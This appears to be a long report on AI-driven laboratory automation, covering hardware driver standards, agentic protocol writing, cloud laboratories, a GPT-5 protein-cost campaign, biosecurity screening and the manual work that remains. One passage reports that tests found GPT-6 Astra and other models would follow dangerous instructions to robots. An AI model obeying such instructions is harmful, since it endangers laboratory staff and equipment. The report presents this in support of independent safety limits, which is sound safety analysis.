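Newer systems try to make protocols independent of the machines that run them. Protocols usually contain hardware-specific details, as *LabCompiler* (2026) points out, so moving one to another instrument often means rewriting the code. LabCompiler first checks the written protocol for errors and gaps, then converts it into a device-independent form. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes software that turns one liquid-handling protocol into commands for machines from different makers. The software simulates the run beforehand to check that no well runs dry or overflows and no moving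 parts collide. AutoDNA, the system in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), also shares machine time among several users.

A simulation is useful only if it starts from the laboratory's actual state. The software in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) keeps a digital copy of a line with a Hamilton liquid handler, a reader and a small arm. Its drivers are based on PyLabRobot, a free programming framework. An AI agent can try commands on a duplicate of the digital copy, and the software checks them again just before execution in case something has changed.

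Language models can also write the protocols. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) added an AI agent to EOS, an orchestration program, and the agent produced a successful protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time. All three test laboratories were simulated, so the result shows that the agent can write protocols the software accepts, but it is much weaker evidence that real liquids and plates would behave as expected.

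### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic released the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) as a research preview to selected laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. It began as a collaboration with Janelia. Each device gets a driver that uses the same few basic commands, mainly "read" (to get a temperature, for example) and "write" (to set one). The driver also makes the device visible to other devices and to AI agents on the network.

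The main difference from SiLA 2 is that MHS drivers are meant for a language model to read. Users add notes in ordinary language about things the code may not show, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver turns these into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. Fortune (2026) reports that MHS is supposed to work with any company's language model.

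An agent can control the devices one command at a time, but is often too slow. Instead, it can work out a procedure by trial and error and save it as a script, which then runs without the agent. QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, used this method on a laser that keeps losing its exact frequency. Four people had spent several months writing a recovery script that worked 58% of the time. Claude, Anthropic's language model, experimented unattended overnight and produced a script that succeeded in 695 of 700 tests.

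#### How much time it saves

Anthropic says that integrating laboratory hardware usually takes weeks or months and that MHS reduces this to "hours or minutes". The partners' reports partly support this. The Carnegie Mellon software took about eight hours. At Janelia, adding a camera used to take several days and now takes minutes. A student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in less than a week, or about a working day each, including writing the drivers. So minutes may be realistic for adding a device to a system that already works, while a new line is likely to take days.

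The baselines are less certain. noze compares Carnegie Mellon's eight hours with the "several weeks" that a vendor usually needs. Mint, drawing on a report in *Nature*, quotes researchers at the same university as saying that a setup that traditionally takes months took a few hours. Nobody seems to have timed a second team connecting the same instruments without MHS. A better driver format may also account for only part of the time saved, because a capable language model could have written much of the same code without it.

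All these figures come from Anthropic or from laboratories it gave early access to, and no independent measurement appears to exist. Outsiders could not easily have made one at first, because the specification was still unpublished in late August. The saving is probably real, because a drop from weeks to eight hours would still be a saving even if the estimate were far off. Its typical size is unknown, and early partners are likely to have chosen projects they expected to work.

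#### Settings that a connection does not supply

Cristian Ponce, who runs the laboratory automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, told *Nature* that robots need very specific programming for pipetting, including the liquid's viscosity, how fast to draw it up and where to position the pipette. Experienced technicians know many of these settings but have never written them down. A driver can let an agent set the draw speed, but it does not supply the correct value.

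This objection is strong, especially since Tetsuwan is one of the companies using MHS. In tests at the drug company Genentech, Claude searched for such settings by trying different speeds for water and for a protein solution and comparing the results with an expert's transfers on the same plate. It settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which Genentech's specialists considered reasonable. But it needed the expert's transfers as a reference, and its error for the protein solution was about 11 times its error for water.

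Then bubbles formed in the protein solution. Claude treated the resulting errors as software faults and retried in the same well, which made more foam, as the trade publication R&D World also reports. People had to tell it to move to a clean well and mix less. It followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson for later use.

Measuring these settings properly can take thousands of tests. Tetsuwan made 9,143 test dispenses with just four liquids, after which its software could predict the precision of repeated dispensing about 12% more accurately than the manufacturer's specification. Laboratories could divide the work by sharing such data, but a new enzyme mixture or a different brand of tip might need fresh tests.

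### AutoLabs and the work of translation

Even when a machine is fully connected, someone has to turn a scientist's request into instructions for it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State has a large liquid handler called Big Kahuna, which can also heat, stir and filter samples. Turning a request into instructions for Big Kahuna can take weeks of discussion between a scientist and an engineer, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

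*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha et al., 2025) describes a system of AI agents that does this translation. A supervising agent communicates with the scientist and passes work to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add steps such as heating, and put the steps in order. Another agent checks the protocol. Rule-based code then writes the machine's instruction file, because it does this more reliably than a language model.

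The researchers compared 20 configurations of the agents on five benchmark experiments, running each configuration ten times and scoring the protocols against human-written ones. The experiments ranged in difficulty from a set of eight calibration samples to a series of timed reactions across two sets of vials.

One experiment called for ethylene carbonate, a battery solvent, at up to 1% of a 500 µL mixture. The machine had to add it from a stock that was itself only 1% ethylene carbonate, so a 0.4% mixture needed 200 µL of stock, which contains 2 µL of the solvent. Models without step-by-step reasoning treated the stock as pure, which would make the mixture 100 times too weak. Reasoning models mostly avoided this mistake.

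The configuration with the most accurate amounts had a typical error of about 3% of the range of correct amounts. A different configuration was best at choosing the right steps, with an average score of about 0.87 out of 1. The agents used GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models, so newer ones might well do better.

R&D World reports that AutoLabs' instruction files for the first four experiments always loaded, but that the fifth occasionally had problems, so PNNL's claim that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully in every instance is generous. A file that loads may also contain the wrong steps. The physical robot fully executed only two of the five experiments, and the evaluation took place in one laboratory with one instrument.

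An expert engineer working with AutoLabs improved its protocols considerably, but did not notice that some stirring commands were missing or that an unwanted delay had disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the protocols were less accurate than when it proceeded without their input. AutoLabs could therefore save an engineer a lot of time, but this test gives little reason to let newcomers run the machine without an engineer.

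### What software can remove

Software can now do much of the work of writing drivers, scripts and schedules, but a person or machine still has to move the equipment, make fixtures, connect tubing, calibrate the instruments and run known samples to validate the results. Suppose these physical jobs take 100 of the 400 hours in the earlier example. If AI does the other 300 hours of work 50 times faster, the total falls to 106 hours and the break-even point falls from 80 runs to 22. If all 400 hours of work were done 50 times faster, the break-even point would be two runs.

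Bai and colleagues have automated some of the physical work as well. Their system, which uses the language model GPT-6 Astra, builds a simulated copy of the laboratory from photographs and equipment details, practises its movements there and then refines them on real machines. In one test, the system designed and 3D-printed a vial holder that a stirring device needed. One of two ordinary fixed robot arms with grippers then took the holder off the printer, lined it up using a camera and pressed it into its slot.

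It also did some calibration on RoboChem-Flex, the flow system for light-driven reactions. In about 90 minutes, it built a simulated copy and a model of the system's 28 fluid channels. After further trials with real liquid, it could predict to within 1.4 seconds when liquid would reach a sensor, on trips that took five to ten minutes. Those tests used one solvent, with the lamp off, in tubing that people had already installed.

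The system still needed a lot of human help. In the quantum-dot experiment, people made the stock solutions, pipetted them into the source plate and approved the plan. On RoboChem-Flex, an operator had to help determine how far a needle should descend, because the cameras could not show it. The arm could insert plates accurately only once it had a force-torque sensor. The system coordinated robots across several workstations only in simulation. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering time it saves, and describe doing so as the next step.

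Safety checks add to the validation work. Bai and colleagues argue that limits on speed and force must not depend on the language model refusing dangerous instructions, since tests on real robots found that GPT-6 Astra and other models would follow them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. Manufacturers that rely on such functions may need an outside body to assess them.

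A finished line also needs staff. PNNL employs a systems engineer who programs and operates Big Kahuna and trains other users. Public figures for hours of upkeep are scarce, but upkeep can change the break-even point considerably. If it takes four hours a week, a laboratory that does four runs a week spends an extra hour on each, which moves the break-even point from 80 runs to 100. With one run a week, upkeep takes four of the five hours that the run saves, and the laboratory needs 400 runs, or nearly eight years, to recover its 400 hours.

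## Running experiments in cloud laboratories and company-owned automated labs

A laboratory that runs one experiment a week may take years to save as much labour as it spent on automation. A cloud laboratory spreads that labour, and the cost of the machines, over many remote customers.

### From order to data

Suppose a biologist wants to know how pure a protein is. At Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the first cloud laboratory companies, she would post a tube of the protein and write out the experiment in the company's software, choosing a chromatograph and setting details such as the injection volume and flow rate. As The Guardian explained in 2022, a scientist can write "mix the samples" in a paper, but has to give a cloud laboratory the mixing speed and time.

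Someone at the laboratory would unpack and store the tube. Once the chromatograph was free, a screen on a trolley would show an operator what to fetch and where to load it. The instrument would run the separation, and the software would return the data with a record of conditions such as room temperature. The biologist could then order her next experiment from home. Some of Emerald's customers have written algorithms that adjust the next experiment for them, which turns a cloud laboratory into a self-driving one.

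Drug companies have long sent experiments to contract research organisations, whose scientists help to design the work. Emerald Cloud Lab's *CloudCase Pragma x ECL* contrasts this service with cloud laboratories, whose customers make all the scientific decisions themselves. A cloud laboratory provides the equipment and does the bench work, but its customers have to know which instruments they need and why.

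### Emerald's operators

When a Guardian reporter toured Emerald's Californian laboratory by remote-controlled robot at 1 a.m., more than 100 instruments were running and only a few people were there. They loaded samples and reagents, unwrapped parcels, lifted large containers of liquid and worked with the few instruments that nobody could automate.

Emerald Cloud Lab originally hired scientists and technicians for this work, but it gave them too little room for creativity. The company replaced them mostly with former Amazon employees, paying them twice what they had earned before. Much of the job is logistics, but Emerald also asks its operators to set up and maintain the robotic instruments and to keep both manual and automated equipment running. It separately advertises for a *Scientific Operations Engineer I* to fix software bugs and setup errors that arise during experiments.

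Strateos, a rival of Emerald, relied more on machinery. It put instruments inside transparent boxes called workcells, and magnetic conveyors and robot arms carried samples between them. Ginkgo's carts work in a similar way. This approach needs fewer people on the floor, but every container has to suit the arms and tracks. Emerald's operators can carry an awkward bottle to an instrument that has no robotic loader.

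### Why a busy laboratory is cheap but slow

Lab Manager reports that Emerald charges a monthly fee lower than the price of a single instrument. Ginkgo charges by the run, starting at $39, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. A typical customer's bill is hard to estimate from these figures, since a project may need hundreds of runs and expensive reagents.

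Whether such prices cover the provider's costs depends on utilisation, the share of available time that the machines are working. Cloud laboratories don't seem to publish this figure, but its effect can be estimated from equipment costs. Emerald's newer laboratory in Austin, Texas, has about 230 machines and more than $30 million worth of equipment, according to Fast Company's *This cloud-based lab uses AI and robotics*. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs about $6 million a year. That is about $3 per machine-hour if every machine runs around the clock, or $30 at 10% utilisation, before paying for staff, the building or reagents.

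High utilisation also creates queues. In a simple model of one machine, with jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is

W = T × u / (1 − u)

where *T* is the average length of a job and *u* is the utilisation. If jobs take an hour on average, the wait is one hour at 50% utilisation and nine hours at 90%. Customers with a long list of independent tests may not mind, but someone whose experiments depend on one another would wait nine hours before each one.

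Queues can also change an experiment. Smith and colleagues, who ran the protein experiments with GPT-5, meant to incubate most plates for 20 hours, but some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when Ginkgo's laboratory was busy.

Sharing a laboratory works best when customers want similar protocols, because each unusual one takes extra work to integrate, which the provider must charge for or absorb. Paul Freemont, who helped to develop several automated laboratories in Britain, told The Guardian that cloud laboratories did not yet offer all the protocols a biologist might need. A company with enough routine work to fill an automated line has good reason to buy its own, so cloud laboratories can lose the customers with the most work as well as those with unusual needs.

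### Emerald, Strateos and Carnegie Mellon

Emerald moved to Texas in 2023. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the company planned to cut 30 jobs and close its San Francisco offices, and that it blamed a lack of suitable buildings in the area. The explanation is believable because the Austin laboratory is seven times the size of the old one. The new laboratory can run up to 500 experiments at once, but how many it usually runs is unknown.

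Strateos changed its business more fundamentally. In January 2020 it began running a robotic laboratory in San Diego for the drug company Eli Lilly, which had designed it as part of a $90 million expansion there (Eli Lilly, 2020). In April 2023, Strateos announced that it would concentrate on designing private cloud laboratories at its customers' sites, because that was what drug companies wanted. In 2024, Lilly sold most of the San Diego laboratory to Arctoris, a contract research organisation, which moved the automation to Oxford, England, as Fierce Biotech reported.

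SAMPLE, the protein-engineering system, ran on Strateos's equipment. Its software, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, chose new versions of an enzyme that breaks down complex sugars. The machines assembled the genes, made the proteins in cell extract and measured how much heat they could withstand. Four copies of the software searched separately, and each found enzymes that tolerated temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the ones it started with. In principle, researchers elsewhere could order the same experiments without building anything, but only while Strateos offered them.

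Carnegie Mellon University hired Emerald to build a cloud laboratory for its own scientists. A researcher had impressed the university by using Emerald to recreate years of PhD experiments in a few weeks. That comparison overstates the time the cloud laboratory saved, because the researcher already knew which experiments were worth doing.

The project took longer than planned. Castellanos (2021) reported that it had a budget of $40 million and was expected to finish by the summer of 2022. Work was still in progress in January 2023, when Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023) described a 16,000-square-foot site with more than 200 instruments. By December 2024, Emerald was recruiting staff for the lab (Emerald Cloud Lab, *Laboratory Operator I, II, & III (CMU Cloud Lab)*, 2024).

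The university now has a larger AI Science Foundry. Huerta and colleagues report that it covers 60,000 square feet and has over 80 major instruments, with mobile robots that carry samples between stations. *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*, published by the university, reports more than 80 robotically controlled instruments across two cloud laboratories. The drop from 200 may only mean that the newer figure leaves out smaller or manual equipment. The US National Science Foundation will provide up to $20 million over four years. The university hopes the Foundry will cut the time some discoveries take "from decades to years", but most of the research it lists is still to come.

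### Ginkgo's change of business

Ginkgo used to concentrate on engineering cells for other companies. In 2024 it was cutting costs and leaving several buildings in Massachusetts and Europe, according to Ginkgo Bioworks (2024). Its revenue fell from $227 million in 2024 to $170 million in 2025, when it lost $313 million. In February 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced it would focus on automated laboratories and sell its biosecurity business.

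Ginkgo Bioworks opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers on 2 March, with more than 70 instruments. A customer submits a protocol in ordinary language, and an AI agent replies with a price and an assessment of whether the machines can run it. The company also plans to move all its research services onto the automated system and remove its traditional benches.

Ginkgo Bioworks' revenue was $19 million in the first quarter of 2026, half that of a year earlier, mainly because the company was still dropping projects. By the third quarter, revenue had recovered to $28 million, close to the $29 million of a year earlier. The company still lost $41 million in that quarter and used $27 million of its cash, leaving $285 million. At that rate, the cash would last a little over two and a half years. These results cover the whole company, so they don't show whether the cloud laboratory makes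 money.

Ginkgo's recent sales fit the idea that shared laboratories do best with standard work. In the third quarter, 22 customers signed up for its tests of how the body absorbs and breaks down potential drugs, and 20 of them were new to Ginkgo. It can set up such a test once and sell it many times. Like Strateos, it also sells laboratories to organisations that want their own, including the drug company Novo and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where Ginkgo is due to have a 97-robot laboratory working by 2030.

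### The GPT-5 campaign

The six-month protein experiments with GPT-5 were meant to make green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. OpenAI and Ginkgo paid for the work and announced the results in February 2026. In each of the six rounds, which Smith and colleagues number from 0 to 5, GPT-5 designed a batch of plates and Ginkgo's machines ran them. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

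| Step | Plates | Different recipes | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no results or example recipes |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | People added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA and better extract; GPT-5 gained internet access, analysis tools, fuller data and a preprint describing the best published recipe |
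| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | People wrote a rubric for ranking GPT-5's designs |

Before a plate could run, software had to confirm that the design's layout, controls and replicates were correct, that the ingredients were in stock and that the machines could dispense the volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed these checks.

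Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 changed the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more ingredients, which overfilled the wells. Joy Jiao of OpenAI, apparently describing the same incident, told Scientific American that GPT-5 had set the amount of water "to something negative". In the other plate, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, and the wells received only glucose and ribose. The team added a rule to prevent the first error from recurring, but the checks could not show whether a feasible recipe was worth making.

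GPT-5 chose only the recipes. Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the materials, made the extract, wrote all the instructions for the machines and monitored the runs. The contributor list names eight people who prepared extract and eight who loaded materials or did manual experiments.

Running large batches, finding new ingredients and improving the extract probably took up much of the six months. According to Scientific American, GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments, and a typical plate needed 20 hours of incubation. Six such cycles would take about a week, so a faster model would hardly have shortened the campaign.

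### Testing the 40% saving

GPT-5's cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, from work led by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The table gives both figures for these two recipes and for another GPT-5 recipe that worked better in plates. The costs per litre of GPT-5's recipes and all the plate costs were calculated from the published figures.

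| | Published recipe | GPT-5's cheapest | GPT-5's best all-round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 | $1,307 |
| Yield in tubes, grams per litre | 2.39 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Cost per gram in tubes | $698 | $422 | $430 |
| Yield in 384-well plates, grams per litre | about 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Cost per gram in 384-well plates | about $6,700 | about $4,400 | about $1,800 |

The headline figure comes from hand-prepared 2-millilitre tubes, which is reasonable because the published recipe's yield also came from such tubes. In the plates that the machines used, the cheapest recipe yielded only slightly more than the published one, whose plate yield is an estimate from a graph. The all-round recipe yielded much more in plates, but its yield varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.38 grams per litre across eight wells.

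A bigger weakness is that the $698 figure was published by another laboratory. Differences in extract, DNA or technique could explain some of the gap. Testing the published recipe alongside the new ones, with the same extract and DNA, would have been a fairer comparison.

People also made some of the changes that reduced the cost. Extract and DNA account for more than 90% of the cost of the published recipe, which contained 30% extract and about 8.7 nanomoles of DNA per litre. Ginkgo's standard protocol used 25% extract in every well and 5 nanomoles of DNA per litre. The cheapest recipe saved $393 a litre, of which about $329 came from using less extract and DNA and only about $64 from the other ingredients, which GPT-5 controlled. If the yield had stayed the same, using less extract and DNA would alone have lowered the cost to about $560 a gram.

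But GPT-5's recipes gave 27% more protein, even though using less extract and DNA would normally be expected to reduce the yield. Some of the increase came from the new DNA and better extract that people introduced before Step 3. GPT-5 gained its tools and the preprint at the same time, so the jump in performance that followed can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

The preprint gave GPT-5 a strong recipe to build on. GPT-5 had already recommended several of the same ingredients before seeing the preprint, including ribose and cheaper forms of the building blocks of RNA, which is good evidence that it could reason usefully about the chemistry. The final result improves on a published recipe, and chemists usually work this way too. Smith and colleagues compare the result with that recipe, but not with what a chemist or a Bayesian optimiser could have achieved using the same plates.

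Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal", and Ginkgo's improved mixture is now on sale. Its performance with other proteins is less certain. The team tried one of the recipes with 12 other proteins, of which six appeared clearly in a standard test and nine were detected in a more sensitive one. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the saving applies to one protein in one system and that the work still needed experienced operators.

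#### 29,527 recipes or 36,000

Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 recipes in their results, but later in the paper they give totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, which are the figures OpenAI announced. Neither the team nor OpenAI explains the difference. Both pairs of totals average about 62 recipes per plate, so the larger pair may include another 100 similar plates that the team left out of the six steps.

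The smaller total is also inconsistent with the recipes listed for the six steps, which add up to only 28,008. These discrepancies make the scale of the campaign harder to state precisely, but they don't affect the cost comparison, which depends on a few recipes that the team retested in tubes. Scientific American's report that the work took two months is misleading, because the two months cover only Steps 3 to 5.

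### Laboratories that AI companies own or fund

Ginkgo says OpenAI continues to use its laboratory to generate data for AI. Renting lets an AI company start quickly without hiring people to install and maintain instruments. A company that owns its laboratory has more control over priorities and confidential data, and can train models on failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish.

Anthropic has opened its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company will use robots controlled by Claude for some of the work and give other work to outside partners. Anthropic said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, but its research projects remain unclear and the company has not reported any results.

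Deutscher also describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5.1 designed 12 molecules to attach to target proteins. Half succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 10% to 15%. This is promising, though the sample is small. The test took place before the model's release, and the result did not come from the new laboratory.

Lila Sciences, in Massachusetts, calls its automated laboratories "AI Science Factories". Huerta and colleagues, two of whom work for Lila, report that its system has produced mRNA therapies that outperform commercial candidates, as well as better catalysts for making hydrogen. Their article gives no measurements for either result, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the improvements are.

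Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced $300 million in funding in September 2025. It planned to build laboratories where AI systems propose new materials and robots make and test them. Better superconductors were among its first goals. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the laboratories work.

### Screening remote users

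Staff at a cloud laboratory may never meet the person who orders an experiment. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, told The Guardian that providers claim to work only with trusted partners but are keen to open up their market. The providers replied that they review every scheduled experiment and can reject dangerous ones, and that digital records make their customers easier to monitor than people in an ordinary laboratory. Both points are reasonable, and safety depends on how carefully the provider does the checks.

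Before opening an account, the provider screens the customer by confirming who they are, which organisation is responsible for the work and whether the stated purpose makes sense. For orders that involve genetic material, software can compare the sequences with those of known pathogens and toxins. An expert has to examine the matches, because many harmless genes resemble dangerous ones. Some harmful experiments involve no suspicious sequence, so the provider also needs to review the materials and the procedure.

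Access control limits what each approved user can do. A student measuring the purity of proteins doesn't need permission to grow microbes. An AI agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and a named person should be responsible for its orders. The design checks in the GPT-5 campaign restricted the model to listed ingredients and volumes, which left it little room to do anything unexpected. But they were meant to ensure that the plates would run, which doesn't show that an experiment is safe.

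Audit records show who ordered an experiment, who approved it, what the machines did and where the samples went. Investigators can use them to reconstruct an incident if users can't alter them. Someone also has to check the records for unusual patterns while there is still time to intervene. Customers may object to this monitoring, because the records can reveal a drug company's research plans.

Careful screening is expensive compared with the cheapest experiments. If an expert costs $60 an hour and spends half an hour on an order, the review adds $30 to a $39 run. A provider could reduce the cost by approving a protocol once and reviewing it again only when the customer changes the materials, the sequence or the procedure. For a closed loop, it could approve a range of recipes in advance and have software hold any order outside that range for human review.

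## What people still do, and whether general-purpose robots are needed

Cloud laboratories spare scientists the bench work, but operators still load samples and clear up. AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows how much of that work remains when AI agents plan the experiments, program the instruments and schedule their use.

### AutoDNA

AutoDNA works only with DNA and RNA. The preprint that introduced it in July 2025, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describes heaters, a centrifuge, a DNA sequencer and other instruments joined by pipettes and robot arms. The arms carry tubes between known positions, so the hardware is specialised automation. The software is more flexible. When a user types a request, a planning agent drafts a procedure with help from agents that search the literature and track the reagents in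 stock. Other agents write the code and run it.

The software uses the instruments' manuals to reduce each machine to a few functions described in ordinary language. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools tubes, has one function to set the temperature and another to start. The coding agent used these descriptions to write working code for a test that detects a chosen stretch of DNA, whereas without them it wrote only an outline that no machine could run. It also added an unrequested step to close the tubes before heating them, and detected that it had left out a reagent transfer. The results agreed with a manual test on all eight samples.

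A harder task was to improve a method of making DNA in which an enzyme adds one letter at a time. The agents changed the washing liquid, added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of several ingredients, which increased the yield per letter from 93% to 98%. They then tried a shorter reaction, which lowered the yield slightly, and stopped. *Nature* published the work in November 2026. 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the final average as 97.8%, about the same as human experts had published. At that rate, 84% of eight-letter strands would be complete, but only 11% of 100-letter strands. Because the agents could search the literature, matching a published yield is better evidence that they can do the work competently than that they can make discoveries.

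The preprint also claims that AutoDNA tripled throughput by running experiments in parallel. Running versions of the DNA synthesis together took 399 minutes, compared with 1,435 one after another, but a technician would probably have run the tubes side by side too. In a fairer test, three users made different requests that competed for the same instruments. When the heater was busy, the software switched to a thermal cycler, and the work took 304 minutes instead of 473, about 1.6 times as fast.

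The longest experiment stored a message in DNA and read it back. The agents turned the message into 78 short DNA sequences, the machines made, stored and sequenced the strands, and the software recovered the message without error. According to 新浪网, the run lasted 203.5 hours, or about eight and a half days, and took 11,382 hardware operations, roughly one a minute, on more than 20 types of equipment. The preprint reports 9,365 operations in 162.9 hours, so the two versions apparently describe different runs at nearly the same pace. In the preprint, the message was a 46-character quotation from Stephen Hawking. The run took more than three hours per character, so it was a test of coordination and not a practical way to store data.

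### The work left to people

During the storage run, people occasionally cleared away waste and restocked when the software alerted them. The hours they spent are not public, but a high estimate is just under two hours a day. This assumes that each of the 11,382 operations used eight fresh pipette tips, which would have emptied about 950 boxes of 96 tips, or 112 boxes a day, and that each box took a minute of work. The real figure was probably much lower, because many operations only moved a tube or set a temperature.

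Repairs are less frequent but harder to schedule. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that a few equipment failures at AutoDNA required human help. A-Lab, the powder laboratory at Berkeley, had errors in about 3.9% of its samples. At its 2023 rate of 21 samples a day, someone would have to fix a station a little less than once a day.

Preparing materials may take longer than either. According to Turner, people prepared AutoDNA's reagents, built the laboratory and interpreted some of the results. Smith and colleagues credit up to 16 people with preparation and manual work in the protein experiments with GPT-5. If all 16 had worked full time for the whole six months, they would have spent about half an hour on each recipe. This is an upper limit, since most of them presumably had other work, but a lot of manual work can still happen before an automated run begins.

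Alexander Panov, a roboticist at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, gives a longer list in Mosregtoday's *ИИ-лаборатория без людей*. He thinks people are still needed to weigh substances, load furnaces and centrifuges, and carry out non-standard syntheses. But A-Lab already weighs powders and loads furnaces by machine, so some of the jobs on his list are ones that machines can do but most laboratories have not paid to automate. Non-standard work, such as mounting odd-shaped samples at a synchrotron, is harder to automate.

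Living cells need regular feeding, including at weekends, and a single contaminated dish can ruin weeks of work. AutoDNA did not handle cells or animals, but the review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2022 system that grew and handled mammalian cells for long periods without contamination while searching for better ways to turn them into retinal cells.

Animal studies take more of people's time because someone has to handle each animal. If catching, weighing and dosing a mouse takes three minutes, doing this once for 200 mice takes ten hours. A person also has to notice when an animal is ill.

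People will probably also continue to supervise experiments, partly by choice. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who worries that AutoDNA's users are "not in the loop" once a run begins. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a biosafety plan that included human authorisation and a way to pause experiments. Helleckes, Putz and colleagues expect laboratories doing industrial work with living cells to combine AI decisions with continued human involvement, partly because of regulation and safety (*Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*).

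Anyone claiming that a laboratory runs without people should therefore specify for how long and for which jobs. Lin (2026) reports in *China opens first unmanned AI-driven laboratory in Shanghai* that a materials laboratory can do research without human operators and was starting a five-day trial. The laboratory might run for five days on supplies that people loaded beforehand, so even a successful trial would be weak evidence that it could restock or repair itself.

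### Three ways to remove a manual task

If people still do a task by hand, a laboratory can redesign the experiment so the task is no longer needed, add a specialised machine to do it, or use a general-purpose robot that does it much as a person would. Restocking pipette tips is fairly easy to automate.

Acoustic dispensers and washable tips avoid the need to restock tips, although both have the drawbacks described earlier. Where disposable tips are necessary, a storage tower can hold full boxes and pass them to the liquid handler. If a line uses 40 boxes a day and has room for eight, someone has to restock it about every five hours, including at night. With a tower that holds 200 boxes, one visit every five days is enough. The person still loads the same number of boxes, but can do it on a weekday afternoon.

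A general-purpose robot could fetch boxes from the stockroom, tear off the plastic wrapping, lift the lids and put the boxes in place. This would save the 20 minutes or so a day that people still spend loading, at half a minute a box. That is a small gain for a machine that has to handle torn plastic, and a supplier could make the job easier by selling boxes that the tower accepts unopened.

Handling a mouse is much harder. Researchers can avoid it if cells or a computer model would answer their question. They can also reduce it, for example by using cameras to track the mouse's movement and a scale built into the cage to weigh it. Neither approach works if the study depends on injecting a drug or examining a tumour by touch.

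Specialised machines can supply laboratory animals with water, wash their cages and move the cages to a workbench. A machine for injections would have to hold each animal still without hurting it, and would suit only a narrow range of sizes and procedures. Developing such a machine might be worthwhile for a facility that gives the same injection thousands of times a year, but a university group running a different study every few months would have trouble recovering the cost.

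A general-purpose robot would in principle suit the university group better, since it could use ordinary cages and syringes. But it would have to catch a soft, frightened animal that moves unpredictably, and a rough grip could injure the mouse or stress it enough to change the results. It probably makes sense to remove as much handling as possible first, then mechanise the cages, and leave the remaining contact to trained people.

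### Evidence on flexible robots

The best evidence for robots that work in ordinary laboratories comes from the University of Liverpool. In 2020, its researchers reported in *A mobile robotic chemist* that a robot arm on a wheeled base had run 688 experiments in eight days. It carried vials between instruments to find a better mixture for making hydrogen from water with light. The robot found its position with laser scanning and touch, and did not need to recognise objects by sight. The best mixture was six times as active as the ones it started with.

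A later Liverpool system, described in *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (2024), used mobile robots to carry samples from a synthesis machine to analytical instruments that human researchers also used. Using existing equipment is one of the main advantages of a general-purpose robot, and these robots did it with little dexterity. They mostly had to move containers and operate a few prepared instruments. The AutoDNA preprint describes the Liverpool system as limited to simple organic chemistry with procedures set in advance, which is fair, though AutoDNA has its own limits.

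General-purpose robots need to handle more varied objects with less preparation. Many developers hope to achieve this with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *AutoBio* (Lan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in a simulated biology laboratory. The simulation recreated real instruments, including their changing displays, and transparent containers, which are hard to make out on camera. Leading models had significant gaps in precise manipulation, visual reasoning and following instructions.

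A simulation can be easier than a real laboratory, because nothing wears out or leaks unless the programmers included it. A model may also do worse in simulation than it would in a real laboratory if the simulated contact or lighting is unrealistic. Robot models are improving quickly, so these results may not hold for long, but they suggest that the models are weak in the skills laboratory work needs most.

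Small error rates also add up over a long procedure. If a robot succeeds at 99% of its movements and a procedure needs 50 of them, it finishes without a mistake only 60% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it would have to succeed at 99.9% of its movements. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can finish as often with a lower success rate per movement, provided the failed attempts don't spill the sample.

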